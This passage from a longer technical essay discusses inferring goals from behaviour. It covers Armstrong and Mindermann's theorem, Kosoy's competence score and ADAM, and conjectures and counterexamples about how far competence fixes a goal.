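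### What the competence score assumes

Kosoy's score does distinguish them, because it gives credit to a goal only if the person serves it better than most of the baseline would. The table applies the score to the walker who made eight of the ten right turns for exit A.

| What the walker wants | Planner | Competence score | Description cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | Finds the way fairly well | 4.2 bits | 2 bits | 2.2 bits |
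| Nothing | Makes these ten turns whatever the goal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| These ten turns, listed one by one | Takes the best option | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Any turns but these | Takes the worst option | 0 bits | 10 bits | −10 bits |
| To keep off A's route | Heads fairly reliably for what it doesn't want | 0.02 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

Reversing a goal adds almost nothing to the length of its description, but a walker who does well by the original goal does worse by the reversed one than almost any random walker. This makes the pair easy to reject by competence, although Occam's razor can't reject it.

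This doesn't refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined until someone specifies how likely each planner is. Kosoy's formula in effect does this by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one that no amount of observation can establish. They expect some such assumption to work because people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, which the theorem implies they can do only by sharing assumptions. The competence score would misjudge a person who sabotaged everything they cared about, but such people are presumably rare.

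The assumption does not cover particular biases, which are Armstrong and Mindermann's main concern. In one of their examples, an anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account treats this as a bias, and must specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A rival account is that these people have an odd preference for paying more when their number ends in high digits. If the rule behind the bias is short, the patching argument guarantees at most a tie between the two accounts.

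### Whether any policy can count as optimal

Kosoy replied to the degenerate pairs, as she had to the contrived goal, that a goal explains a policy only if the policy is much more complex than the goal. The reader who had proposed the wrapper program objected that if the wrapper adds only a few bits, a policy can never be much more complex than a reward it maximises, because any trick that shortens the reward also shortens the policy. Kosoy answered that this is true of the reward for following the policy but not of other rewards.

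The two rewards differ in how much computation it takes to find the best policy for each. The contrived reward already specifies the action to take in every situation, but finding the best policy for "win at chess" requires an enormous search. The reader is right if the computation needed for search is ignored, so Kosoy's measures either penalise computation or use a prior that no program can compute.

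Armstrong and Mindermann say that their results extend to measures of complexity that include computing time, so penalising computation alone does not avoid the theorem. Kosoy's answer relies on subtracting the goal's complexity from the policy's, whereas the theorem adds the complexities of the planner and the reward.

Another reader objected that Kosoy's conjectures wouldn't show that an observer can infer a goal, since two goals may have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that an observer who sees the best possible policy can copy it. The goal matters when the observed policy is only the best available with little computation, and then the observer needs to know the goal only well enough to improve on that policy.

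### Whether the theorem proves too much

One critic of the theorem accepts the degenerate pairs but doubts that they are simpler than the reasonable pair. The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the reasonable pair is far from it. Armstrong and Mindermann label that second claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. They argue that human biases are complicated, that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method of extracting goals from behaviour despite long effort.

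The critic replies that the reasonable pair could be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Listing the walker's ten turns takes 10 bits, while "A's route, except at these two forks" takes about 7.8. If that is the shortest description of the walk, then even the goal "exactly these ten turns" is shortest when it mentions A's route, so that goal can't be simpler than the account that contains A's route. The critic adds that the argument against the reasonable pair would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Anyone could replace the laws of nature with the single law "everything that happens, happens", yet physicists prefer real laws.

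Armstrong answered that the reasonable pair must contain more information than the policy, because it also determines how far each choice falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, either zero everywhere or the same at every step. He compared the reasonable pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures, which must be larger than a file that unpacks into one of them unless the pictures are closely related. The critic's hypothesis is in effect that the policy and the shortfall are closely related, and Armstrong took the failure to find a simple link as evidence against it.

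The critic seems right that the conjecture is open, but the reversed pair doesn't depend on it. Two versions of a physical theory that differ by a double reversal make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one a physicist uses. Two accounts of a person that differ in this way also make the same predictions, but the choice matters because an assistant would do opposite things depending on which one it used.

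Armstrong and Kosoy also disagree about the purpose of attributing goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Kosoy's score follows this idea by attributing a goal when it describes the policy efficiently. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that the purpose is to learn people's preferences so that someone can satisfy them, and that the most compact description may not be a good guide to those preferences. On that view, a tie between "the" and "teh" is a failure even if both goals predict the typing equally well.

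### Beliefs and goals together

Some of the ambiguity doesn't come from errors. *Policy Alignment* cites a result by the decision theorists Jeffrey and Bolker that even a perfectly rational agent's choices don't determine its probabilities and utilities separately. Someone who insures a house against floods may think floods are fairly likely and moderately bad, or unlikely and very bad. Alice's fold at poker was ambiguous for a similar reason.

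The article proposes leaving beliefs and desires combined. A helper that wants to do what a rational person would like it to do needs only the combination, because every way of dividing it into beliefs and desires leads to the same choice. Kosoy similarly suggests recovering the product of the prior and the goal when an observer has to infer both at once.

If the planner in the maze believed that a key works twice, the combination would include that false belief, and a helper that acted on the combination would waste keys too. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* raised the same problem with a lottery, arguing that an assistant that knows the winning numbers should surely buy the ticket, even though the person would expect it to lose. The author replied that a person who trusts the assistant's judgement about lottery tickets would approve of the purchase, and that a person with reason to distrust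 that judgement shouldn't want the assistant to buy the ticket.

### How far competence determines the goal

The weights in Kosoy's formula favour some goals over others, but she hasn't proved that the favoured goal is close to the real one. In notes on the method behind PreDCA, she suspects that the goal becomes somewhat ambiguous whenever g is finite, as it is for everybody who makes mistakes. She hopes an AI system could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. In 2023 she added that an observer can presumably infer a goal almost perfectly only from an agent that is already close to perfect, and such an agent has little to gain from help. For everyone else, mistakes in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. To get around this, she suggests giving the helper some advantage over the person, such as more information or faster computation.

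She first tried to prove uniqueness for near-perfect behaviour. In 2020 she conjectured that if a policy does extremely well by two different pairs of goal and prior, then the best policy for one pair loses very little when judged by the other. An assistant could then act safely on either pair. She soon thought that the formal statement was false, though another version might work.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that always does what is best under the Solomonoff prior. According to the 2023 conjecture, if AIXI has the same policy for two computable goals, those goals must be locally equivalent. This means that around any course of events, multiplying the first goal by a positive number and adding a constant gives the second. Such a change doesn't affect any choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect which day is warmer.

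A commenter suggested that the best strategy in Go would stay the same if some strange position that a good player never reaches counted as −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample. If any goal is changed to zero after some action that the perfect policy never takes, that policy is still the best one for both the original and the changed goal, but the two goals are not equivalent after that action. She listed four possible repairs.

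- Let goals depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions.
- Use a special class of rewards that she calls instrumental reward functions.
- Compare the goals only along the path that the policy actually follows, which may be too weak for an assistant that has to do better than the person.
- Require the policy to be the best one even after actions it would never take, although she doesn't know how to extend this to finite g.

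The commenter then showed that the first repair isn't enough. Suppose an agent sees a series of green and red lights, and cares only about the number of green lights before the first red one. One goal gives a run of k green lights the value 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and another gives it 1 − 3⁻ᵏ.

| Green lights before the first red | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
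| 3 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| No red light ever | 1 | 1 |

A longer run always scores higher under both goals. Under a reasonable prior, in which one button is the most likely to keep the lights green, the best policy for both is to keep pressing that button. But risky options can rank differently under the two goals. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of endless green lights, and a run of one otherwise, scores higher than a certain run of two under the first goal (0.80 against 0.75) but lower under the second (0.867 against 0.889). Multiplying by one constant and adding another therefore cannot turn one column into the other.

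The commenter acknowledged a weakness in this counterexample. "Keep pressing the same button" is a very short program, so the policy has a tiny competence score, and the conjecture might still hold for policies that no program can match. The commenter suspected that it wouldn't, but found it hard to construct a counterexample. Kosoy has since marked the original conjecture as false and left open whether other versions are true.

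Kosoy's own counterexample works because a perfect agent never shows what it would do after a mistake. A person whose hand slips at random sometimes ends up in situations that a perfect agent would avoid, and what they do there affects their expected utility. Two goals that differ only in such situations can then get different scores. Nobody has proved that this makes the goal unique, but random errors would help an observer in this case.

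### Powerful searchers with short programs

The commenter who objected that ADAM underrates hard search gave an argument for how low the score could go. It uses a program that combines a general search method of C bits, a goal of K(U) bits, and a number n that sets how long to search. This number can be enormous and still have a short description. For example, the Ackermann function grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is far too large to write out in digits, yet naming it takes only a few bits. If n is the function's value at (k, k), the program takes about C + K(U) + log₂k bits and can search almost without limit for ways to achieve its goal.

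This program is about C + log₂k bits longer than the goal, so its ADAM score for U can't exceed that. The policy could get a much higher score only if it were a surprisingly good way of pursuing some much simpler goal. But the same search aimed directly at that simpler goal would presumably do at least as well, with a program just as short relative to its goal. The commenter concluded that the score is at most about 2C + log₂k, but acknowledged that "presumably" marks an unproven step.

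Kosoy's remedy is to penalise computing time. A search of that size then receives a very large penalty, and a policy that only such a search could produce scores very high. She expects a realistic version of ADAM to use a prior that favours programs that are short and need little computation.

The patching argument still holds after this change. Looking up errors in a list takes very little time, so patching the program adds about s bits under the new measure, as it did under the old one.

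Recent work is more relevant to the definitions than to these open questions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of goals that assign a utility to each possible history. Some hypotheses in AIXI's prior predict only the beginning of a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Kosoy's score also averages utility over the Solomonoff prior, so it needs a convention for handling these incomplete histories. The choice of convention could affect which policies count as doing at least as well as the person.
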